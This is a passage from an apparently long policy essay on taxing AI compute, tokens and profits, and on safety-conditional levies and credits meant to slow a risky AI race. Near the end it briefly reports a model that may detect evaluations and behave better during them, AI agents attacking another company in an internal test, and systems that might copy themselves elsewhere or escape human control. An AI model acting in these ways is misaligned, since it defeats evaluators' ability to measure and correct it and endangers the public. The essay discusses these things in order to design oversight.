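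Mowshowitz made this argument against a tax on each request to a model, which Slesinsky (2023) had proposed in *Brian Slesinsky on AI taxes (from my email)*. Slesinsky was worried about a different danger, that of people letting models run on their own, because he thought AI was relatively safe while a person supervised each step. Mowshowitz doubted that the tax would discourage this either, because requests are so cheap that only a prohibitive rate would deter anyone.

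A percentage tax avoids the bias towards stronger models. At 10%, the two jobs would cost $1.10 and $1.65, so the customer would stay with the small model. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax paid only by final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. That suits their aim of replacing tax revenue from workers who lose their jobs, but it makes the tax less useful for slowing AI development.

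Even a percentage tax on token sales can push a developer towards research. Suppose a developer can use an hour on its servers either to earn $10 from customers or to do research that it values at $9.50. Without a tax, it serves the customers. If a token tax leaves it with $9 from the sale, it does the research instead, which isn't taxed because the developer doesn't sell those tokens. This matters more as developers use their own models to build the next ones.

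The tax would also reduce what developers earn. If customers refused to pay more than they do now, a 10% token tax would take about 9% of their payments. This would act much like a small tax on winnings, and investors would have less reason to fund the next model. A company short of cash might then slow down, but Alphabet could move servers from serving customers to research.

Some people want to slow AI by taxing its use, but their aim is to protect jobs. Representative Casar's bill would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts, according to one of its sponsors quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) proposes that an independent body adjust the rate, taxing AI use when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty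 about jobs. But if wages were rising while developers raced, the government would be paying people to use more AI.

### Revenue and slowing

Gordon and Patel argued in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (Tax Policy Center, August 2026) that the aims of slowing AI and raising money conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks the activity it taxes, so one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI down.

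How much the aims conflict depends on how developers respond to the price of compute. The table shows two invented cases in which developers spend $100bn a year before the tax. In the first, they have a fixed budget and buy as much compute as it covers. In the second, they are more sensitive to price, and doubling it cuts the amount of compute they buy by three quarters.

| Compute tax | Fixed budget: fall in compute | Fixed budget: revenue | Price-sensitive: fall in compute | Price-sensitive: revenue |
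|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | $9bn | 17% | $8bn |
| 50% | 33% | $33bn | 56% | $22bn |
| 100% | 50% | $50bn | 75% | $25bn |
| 300% | 75% | $75bn | 94% | $19bn |

If developers have fixed budgets, a higher tax rate both raises more money and slows them more, so the two goals do not conflict. If developers are sensitive to price, revenue peaks at a rate of 100%, and the goals conflict beyond that point. A finance minister seeking the most revenue would stop there, although raising the rate to 300% would cut the remaining compute by another three quarters.

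The conflict between raising money and slowing the race is sharpest for a tax on training above a threshold. If every developer stayed below the threshold, the tax would fully succeed in slowing them but collect nothing. A chip tax has a much wider base, so it would still raise money from banks and supermarkets after frontier developers had cut back. An energy tax could raise a steady income because it would change behavior so little. Gordon and Patel expect the cost of a token tax to spread across the economy, which makes it better at raising money than at slowing the race.

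They also say that a tax on true windfalls wouldn't discourage AI use, because it wouldn't reduce the investment that produces them. That holds for profits nobody expected, but investors in frontier developers expect a windfall, so taxing it could reduce their investment.

The conflict could also affect how easily a tax passes Congress. Faivre and Cen note that tax bills can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while many other laws need a supermajority to overcome a filibuster. This gives a tax an advantage over a ban on large models. But reconciliation is for measures that change the budget, so a tax that nobody expected to raise money might not qualify.

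### What the critics answer

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that a compute tax would slow productivity growth, push investment abroad, do little to protect the tax base and address a wave of unemployment that is unlikely to come. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters into those who fear job losses and other disruption and those who want a new source of revenue, and argues mainly that both groups are too confident about the future.

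Most of these arguments don't address the case for using a tax to slow a dangerous race. ITIF calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether developers skip safety tests. Reason also relies on Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who compare taxing AI computing resources to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. But they write that they consider taxes only as a way to raise revenue, and leave out taxes meant to reduce harms from AI development, including existential risk.

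The productivity objection does apply, because slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to growth in a $30trn economy, and a tax postpones all of it by eight months. Annual output would then be about $100bn lower than without the tax for as long as the extra growth continued. People who think the delay would lower the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point may consider it worth that loss, but it will seem a waste to anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary or agrees with Albrecht, who in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares compute to ladders that everyone should be able to afford.

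ITIF's point about investment moving abroad is the most serious for the racing argument. ITIF says companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, and that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a centre for AI. If building abroad cost 20% more than building at home, an American tax on data centres could raise the cost of compute by at most 20% before companies left. Taxing American developers' compute wherever it is located would prevent this, but Chinese developers still wouldn't pay the tax. Wyden's staff haven't decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers.

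Measurement is a bigger problem for token taxes than for compute taxes. A critic in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks how anyone could identify a single token. Irwin and colleagues, who support the tax, acknowledge that different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, that developers could misreport their counts, and that companies running models on their own machines could avoid the tax. Cloud companies already record how much compute their customers use. Reason overlooks this difference when it assumes that a compute tax would probably count tokens.

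### More efficient training

A compute tax slows developers less as they learn to do more with the same chips. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a model that becomes able to write the same website with half the computation. The compute tax on that website would halve, while a token tax would stay the same. This leads them to prefer the token tax, but only because they want to tax the value of AI's output.

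Efficiency gains weaken a tax most when it has a fixed threshold. Suppose a training run costs $4bn, the tax applies to spending above $1bn, and the compute needed to train an equally capable model halves every year. The developer pays tax on $3bn this year and on $1bn next year. The year after, it can train the same model untaxed. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then begin to tax universities and small companies.

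Gordon and Patel say that efficiency gains shrink the base of a compute tax, but the base needn't shrink if developers spend the savings on larger models. Revenue could keep rising, as it would have over the past year had the tax existed, even as the tax became less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach.

The tax would also encourage developers to find ways to use less compute, which would weaken its effect. If the tax doubled the price of compute, a technique that halves the compute a developer needs would save twice as much money. A shortage of chips may have similarly encouraged DeepSeek to find the efficiencies behind its cheap models. Other developers, including foreign ones that don't pay the tax, can copy such techniques.

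### How large the tax would have to be

A 50% compute tax would have cost Anthropic almost $4.5bn in the first half of 2026, more than the cash the company generated in those six months. It would add $428bn to the cost of OpenAI's planned compute through 2030. The tax would hurt both companies, but spending is growing so fast that it would cause only a modest delay.

If a developer's budget grows at a yearly rate g and doesn't change in response to a compute tax at rate t, the tax sets back its purchases by

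12 × ln(1 + t) / ln(1 + g) months

The second column of the table uses 84% as a rough proxy for g, based on the latest annual growth in the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. The third column adds the illustrative assumption that the compute needed for a given model halves every year.

| Compute tax | Growth in spending offset | Growth in spending and efficiency offset |
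|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 10% | 1.9 months | 0.9 months |
| 50% | 8.0 months | 3.7 months |
| 100% | 13.6 months | 6.4 months |
| 300% | 27.3 months | 12.8 months |

A 3% tax like Wyden's would offset one to three weeks of growth. A one-year delay would require a tax of 84% if only spending grew, and 268% if efficiency also doubled every year. If compute needs halved every six months, a 50% tax would cause a delay of less than two and a half months. The delays would be longer if the tax also scared investors into cutting budgets, and shorter if they raised budgets to pay it.

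Each of these delays happens only once. Under a constant 50% tax, developers reach every level of compute eight months late, but their compute still grows by 84% a year. Holding that growth to 40% while budgets still grew by 84% would require a tax that started at 31%, rose to 73% in the second year and reached 292% in the fifth. Legislatures rarely agree to such a schedule in advance, and developers expecting the increases would buy as many chips as they could in the first year.

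An eight-month delay could also change who is ahead. If a Chinese developer were six months behind the American leader and didn't pay the tax, a 50% American tax could put the Chinese developer two months ahead. A 10% tax would leave the American developer about four months ahead, but with a third less time for testing before its rival caught up.

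## Levies and credits that depend on safety

A flat tax on profits takes the same share from a developer that spent a year testing its system as from one that skipped the tests. If careless developers win more often, carelessness is still more profitable after the tax. A levy that rises with carelessness can remove that advantage.

Suppose the two equal developers from the beginning are competing for $100bn, but rushing no longer costs them anything. A developer that rushes against a careful rival wins 60% of the time instead of 50%, so on average it earns a fifth more than it would by taking care. Under any flat tax below 100%, it still earns a fifth more after tax.

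Naudé and Dimitri suggest a rate that depends on what the winner builds. The government gives the system a score for friendliness, f, between 0 and 1, and sets the tax at

t = 1 − f

The winner keeps a share f of the prize, equal to its safety score. Suppose careful work scores 0.8 and rushed work scores 0.6. Rushing still wins more often, but a developer that wins by rushing pays 40% of the prize instead of 20%.

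| Expected winnings ($bn) | No tax | Flat tax of 30% | Tax of 1 − f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take care, rival takes care | 50 | 35 | 40 |
| Rush, rival takes care | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| Take care, rival rushes | 40 | 28 | 32 |
| Rush, rival rushes | 50 | 35 | 30 |

Under the conditional tax, each developer takes care whatever the other does, as long as a careless system would score less than four fifths of what a careful one scores. That condition doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so the tax works as well on $10trn as on $100bn. In most models of the race, a flat tax works badly when the prize is very large.

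The conditional tax can also change which developer stays in the contest. In Naudé and Dimitri's contest, the developer that can sustain more research drives the other out. Suppose careless work raises the highest possible chance of success from 50% to 60%, with the other settings as before. Under a flat 30% tax, the careless developer can sustain 3.2 units of research and the careful one 2.5. Under the conditional tax, the careless developer can sustain only 2.6 units and the careful one 3, so the careful developer drives the careless one out.

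Power and prestige weaken the tax, as they weaken any tax on money. If winning also brings power worth $50bn, rushing against a careful rival is worth $66bn after tax, compared with $65bn for taking care. But if the government used a steeper scale, taking all the money from a careless winner and 20% from a careful one, both developers would take care even if the power were worth $300bn. A flat 100% tax couldn't achieve this, because it would leave a careful winner with no more money than a careless one.

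### Credits for safety research

*Racing to Safety* (2026), by the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes a broader system of rewards and penalties. They share Senator Rounds's worry that restrictions on American companies would help China. They also say that AI laboratories spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar on safety, because the laboratories keep the rewards while the public bears the gravest risks. They want the government to offer a tax credit for safety research, give incentives to customers who buy secure products, and recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

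An earlier draft, Eyal and Arbel, in *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, had the same core. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed it, lists the spending that would earn the credit:

- research on making systems behave as their developers intend
- tests of whether an attacker can break a system's defences
- methods for explaining how a system reaches its decisions
- training for staff in secure design

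The credit is based on an American one for drugs that treat rare diseases, which companies would otherwise have little reason to develop. Customers would get a credit for AI that meets the standards of bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, much as they have for efficient appliances and electric cars. Developers would pay a surcharge if they released systems that caused foreseeable harm, for example to critical infrastructure, and would have to return earlier credits after a serious safety failure.

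Eyal-Cohen and Arbel claim that tax incentives can "make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable". This is plausible for a single project. Suppose a safety project costs $100m and saves the company $80m in accidents and lost customers. A 25% credit cuts the cost to $75m, which makes the project profitable. A capability project that costs $100m and earns $150m remains as profitable as before.

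A racing developer that takes care, though, loses time as well as the money it spends on research. In the original invented case, a developer that rushed could expect $4bn more than one that took care. A 25% credit would make up the difference only if careful work involved $16bn of extra safety research. If the prize were $1trn, the extra research would have to come to $376bn.

The credit does somewhat better in the model by Jensen and colleagues, where developers buy compute for both safety and performance. In the earlier table, two identical developers with θ = 1 and no extra cost of disaster face a 36% risk. A 25% credit on safety compute makes them buy 29% more of it, and the risk falls to 34%. They also buy 8% more compute for performance, which makes the race slightly faster, because the prize is worth more effort when it is more likely to survive.

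### Calling ordinary work safety research

The credit gives companies a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research. Often the description would be true, because some work improves both safety and capability. For example, safety researchers helped develop the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which became a standard way to make chatbots useful. Anthropic's estimate of its safety research left out work that advanced safety and capability equally, but a credit would give it a strong reason to include that work. Meta has already claimed a research credit for its data centres.

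If developers managed to relabel all their compute as safety compute, the 25% credit would make all of it a quarter cheaper. In the last example, the risk would return to 36% and the developers would buy a third more compute of both kinds. With a higher θ, the risk would rise above its original level.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) proposes a 25% tax credit for developers that publish their safety research findings, with redactions for security, and spend more on that research than they did the year before. In March 2025, the group began pressing Republicans to include the credit in a budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Publication would expose the most obvious attempts to relabel other work as safety research. It would also let rivals use results that a developer concerned only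 with winning would otherwise keep to itself.

Comparing each year's spending with the last also causes problems. If the credit covers only the increase, an extra $100 of spending this year earns $25 but raises next year's baseline. A company that plans to keep increasing its budget then loses $25 of next year's credit, worth about $23 today, so the real subsidy is roughly $2. If the credit instead covers the whole budget once it exceeds last year's, a company that already spends $1bn could collect $250m for spending one dollar more. A fixed baseline, such as average spending before the law, would avoid both problems for a few years.

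The credit would also favour established companies over OpenAI and Anthropic, which owe little or no tax to set it against. Congress could pay them the credit in cash, but some of it would replace money they already spend on safety, which they could then spend on other research.

Taking credits back after a failure adds little deterrence. A developer that has received $250m in credits can lose only that amount, which is trivial compared with a $100bn prize, and a developer that never applied for the credit loses nothing. The surcharges in the draft could be much larger, so most of the deterrence would have to come from them.

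The customer credit depends on safety attracting buyers. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that it can, citing Volvo, which built its reputation on safety while its competitors focused on horsepower. But a safe car protects its buyer, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't be customers of the company that caused it. A credit for certified products also doesn't address models that a developer uses internally, which can do harm too. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

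### Penalties and rewards between rivals

Developers could also reward and punish each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021) add this possibility to their earlier model of a race, in which unsafe developers move at speed v and safe ones at speed 1. A developer might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the press or refusing to collaborate with it, or reward a rival that works safely by sharing knowledge or staff.

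When v is 1.5 and the prize is very large, unsafe work spreads at risks between 33% and 78%, even though all the developers would earn more by working safely. An incentive should therefore aim to lower the 78% threshold to 33%.

A punisher in this model always works safely and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Doing so also slows the punisher. If both lose the same amount of speed, x, and the race has many rounds, the punisher does better than an unsafe developer when the risk is above roughly

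1 − 1/(3v − 2x)

With v = 1.5, a loss of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 78% to 71%, and a loss of 1 lowers it to 60%. A loss of 1.5 stops both developers from moving when they meet and lowers the threshold to 33%. So even a penalty that hurts the punisher as much as the offender can make the race safer.

However, when every developer works safely, those that leave punishment to others do as well as those willing to punish. If they gradually replace the punishers, unsafe work can spread again. A government can do the punishing without this problem because it doesn't have to win the race.

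Rewards work less reliably than penalties. A developer that rewards a safe rival gives up some of its own speed to make the rival faster, which helps only if the rival gains more speed than the developer loses. If the developer gives up 1.5 and the rival gains 3, the threshold falls to 44%. In other cases, penalties suppress unsafe work at least as well as rewards in the range where incentives could help. Rewards also make safe developers faster, so rewards can improve safety without slowing the race.

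Penalties do harm when the risk is low. Below 33%, Han and colleagues consider unsafe work the better outcome, because the benefit of its extra speed outweighs the harm from disasters. Even at these risk levels, punishing becomes more common if punishers can slow others a lot while losing little themselves, and developers lose useful speed. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) similarly warns about unconditional sanctions in short races. Because rewards don't cause this overregulation, Han and colleagues prefer them when the risk is unknown. They prefer strong penalties for technologies that are clearly dangerous from the start, such as new aircraft.

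This advice counts only what developers gain and lose. Suppose the public also loses ten times as much as the developer in each disaster. Unsafe work is then the better outcome only when the risk is below 3%, and most of what looked like overregulation is sensible caution.

The incentives in the paper change speed, but the same model shows what a conditional tax could do. If a safe winner keeps K times as much of the prize as an unsafe one, safe behaviour spreads when the risk is above

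1 − K/(3v)

A flat tax leaves K at 1 and the threshold at 78%. The threshold falls to 56% if K is 2 and to 33% if K is 3. Taxing safe winners at 10% and unsafe ones at 70% would be enough to raise K to 3. Raising K further would begin to discourage unsafe work that would leave the developers, though perhaps not the public, better off.

### Scoring a system before it does harm

In all these examples, the government or a rival can tell careful work from careless work. Suppose instead that the government's evaluators sometimes miss a rushed system and give it 0.8, the score for a careful one. In the first example of this section, a developer whose rival is rushing would then take care only if the evaluators caught more than 80% of rushed systems.

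A harsher penalty can compensate for poor detection. If the government takes the whole prize from every winner caught rushing, evaluators need to catch only 20% of rushed systems to make rushing less profitable than taking care. But if they catch 30% of rushed systems and also mistake more than one in eight careful systems for rushed ones, rushing becomes more profitable again.

The government could avoid guessing how dangerous a system is by charging the company only after the system does harm, but this would lose most of the deterrence. Suppose a company with $100bn in assets takes a 5% chance of causing $1trn in damage. The expected damage is $50bn, but the company can't pay more than $100bn, so it expects to pay only $5bn. If the catastrophe were bad enough to disrupt the government, the company might pay nothing.

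Developers may also think that the harm won't happen. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that charging for actual damage fails when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. If a release would earn $5bn but might cause a $100bn accident, a developer that must pay for all the damage but puts the chance at 1% expects to pay $1bn, so it will go ahead. If the true chance is 10%, the expected damage is $10bn, twice what the release would earn.

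Charging developers in advance for expected damage solves part of this problem, because the regulator can use its own estimate. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that this can lead developers to experiment too much on the public. An optimistic developer expects a trial to reassure the regulator and lower the tax it pays later, so it runs a larger trial than it should.

A score also gives developers a reason to raise it without making their models safer. If moving from 0.6 to 0.8 saves the winner $20bn, it will look for the cheapest way to get there. It might train its model on questions like those in the test, or move researchers from looking for hidden dangers to working on those the test covers. Anthropic has warned investors that a model may also detect a test and behave better during it. Evaluators can keep their tests secret and change them often, but a company facing a $20bn tax bill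 will want to challenge the tests in court.

Eyal and Arbel acknowledge much of this in their draft. Narotzki reports that they would start with broad categories of spending that inspectors can verify, and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research. According to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website, the tax authority could also draw on its experience with research credits, require detailed records and use the industry's own benchmarks. Records can prove that a company did the research it claimed, but not that the research made its systems safer.

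### Auditors and outside evaluators

The audit laws of Illinois and California (2026) could provide some of the safety measurements these levies and credits need. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, protected its models from theft and reported its accidents. A government could charge a fixed penalty for each failure. But these audits wouldn't produce a safety score for comparing OpenAI's system with Google's.

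Audits can also favor developers that promise less. If each developer is audited against its own safety plan, a developer that promises five tests and runs all five passes, while one that promises 20 and runs 18 fails. A tax that depended on audits would need the same list of tests for every developer.

Outside evaluators look at the systems themselves, so they come closer to measuring f. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already give evaluators less access than promised, and a tax might make this worse. An evaluator's report now helps a developer fix its model, but if it also determined a $20bn tax bill, the developer's employees would have good reason to tell the evaluator less. The law would have to give evaluators a right of access, and someone other than the developer would have to pay them.

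Tax revenue could cover the cost of oversight. Faivre and Cen consider this one of the main reasons to tax AI, because governments struggle to compete with companies for experts and because tools for auditing AI are still immature. A levy of 0.1% on the roughly $740bn that the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026 would raise $740m. Spending that money on oversight might do more for safety than any incentive created by such a small tax.

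Faivre and Cen also like taxes because they can apply to measurable activities, such as electricity use, without setting technical requirements for AI. A tax based on a safety score loses that advantage. The government could keep some of it by basing the tax on facts that are hard to dispute, such as whether evaluators had full access or how many days a developer spent testing before release. For example, it could charge $50m for each day of testing short of 90, so a developer that released its system 30 days early would owe $1.5bn.

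### Rules and liability

A government that can count the days of testing could require 90 of them instead of charging a levy for releasing early. A developer that expects $10trn from winning would pay $1.5bn to release a month early, but a ban enforced by a court would be harder to ignore. A rule that binds every developer also removes a careful developer's fear of losing time to a less careful competitor, at least within one country.

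Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages. The regulator either approves a system or requires a trial of a certain size, then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it widely. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, even though the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. But the model has only one developer, so there is no race, and it assumes that withdrawing a system stops the harm. Withdrawal wouldn't help if someone had already stolen the system or it had copied itself elsewhere.

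A levy works better than a rule when safety is a matter of degree and some developers can improve it more cheaply than others. A rule with a pass mark gives developers no reason to exceed it, whereas a tax of 1 − f rewards every improvement. This helps with ordinary failures, such as bad advice or insecure code, which evaluators can count. But if a system might escape human control, the government needs to decide whether to allow its release at all.

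Liability, an obligation to compensate victims, avoids the need for a safety score because a court assesses the actual damage. But the developer can still go bankrupt or underestimate the danger. The government could require insurance, and insurers would then charge careless developers more. This would work like a levy that depends on safety, set by companies with their own money at stake. But insurers would face the same problem as the government in measuring safety, and no insurer could cover a $1trn catastrophe alone.

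Credits are politically easier than all of these because companies welcome them. They also don't reduce an American developer's lead over a foreign rival, as a domestic penalty might. A credit for published research could sensibly accompany a testing rule, but it would be a weak substitute for one.

The table compares safety credits and penalties with the other taxes, assuming that one country acts alone.

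| Instrument | Motives it reaches | Effect on speed | Effect on safety effort | What the government must measure | Easiest escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits tax | Money, and other motives only if funders want a return | Slows developers that are short of capital; barely slows rich ones | Small if the tax is flat; larger if it spares what losers also earn | Profit, and how much of it comes from AI | Deducting costs or moving profits |
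| Compute tax | All motives, as long as budgets are limited | A delay of months, unless the rate keeps rising | Uncertain, because safety work also needs compute | Chips or computing time | Building abroad |
| Token tax | Money from customers | Slight, and may shift compute to research | Almost none | Tokens or sales | Using models internally |
| Safety credit | Money, and a wish to win if safety work also helps | None, or slightly faster | More of whatever work qualifies | Which spending counts as safety research | Relabelling ordinary research |
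| Safety penalty | Money, and some of the desire for power if the penalty is large | Slows careless developers most | Potentially large if detection is reliable | How careful a developer is before any harm occurs | Working towards the score |
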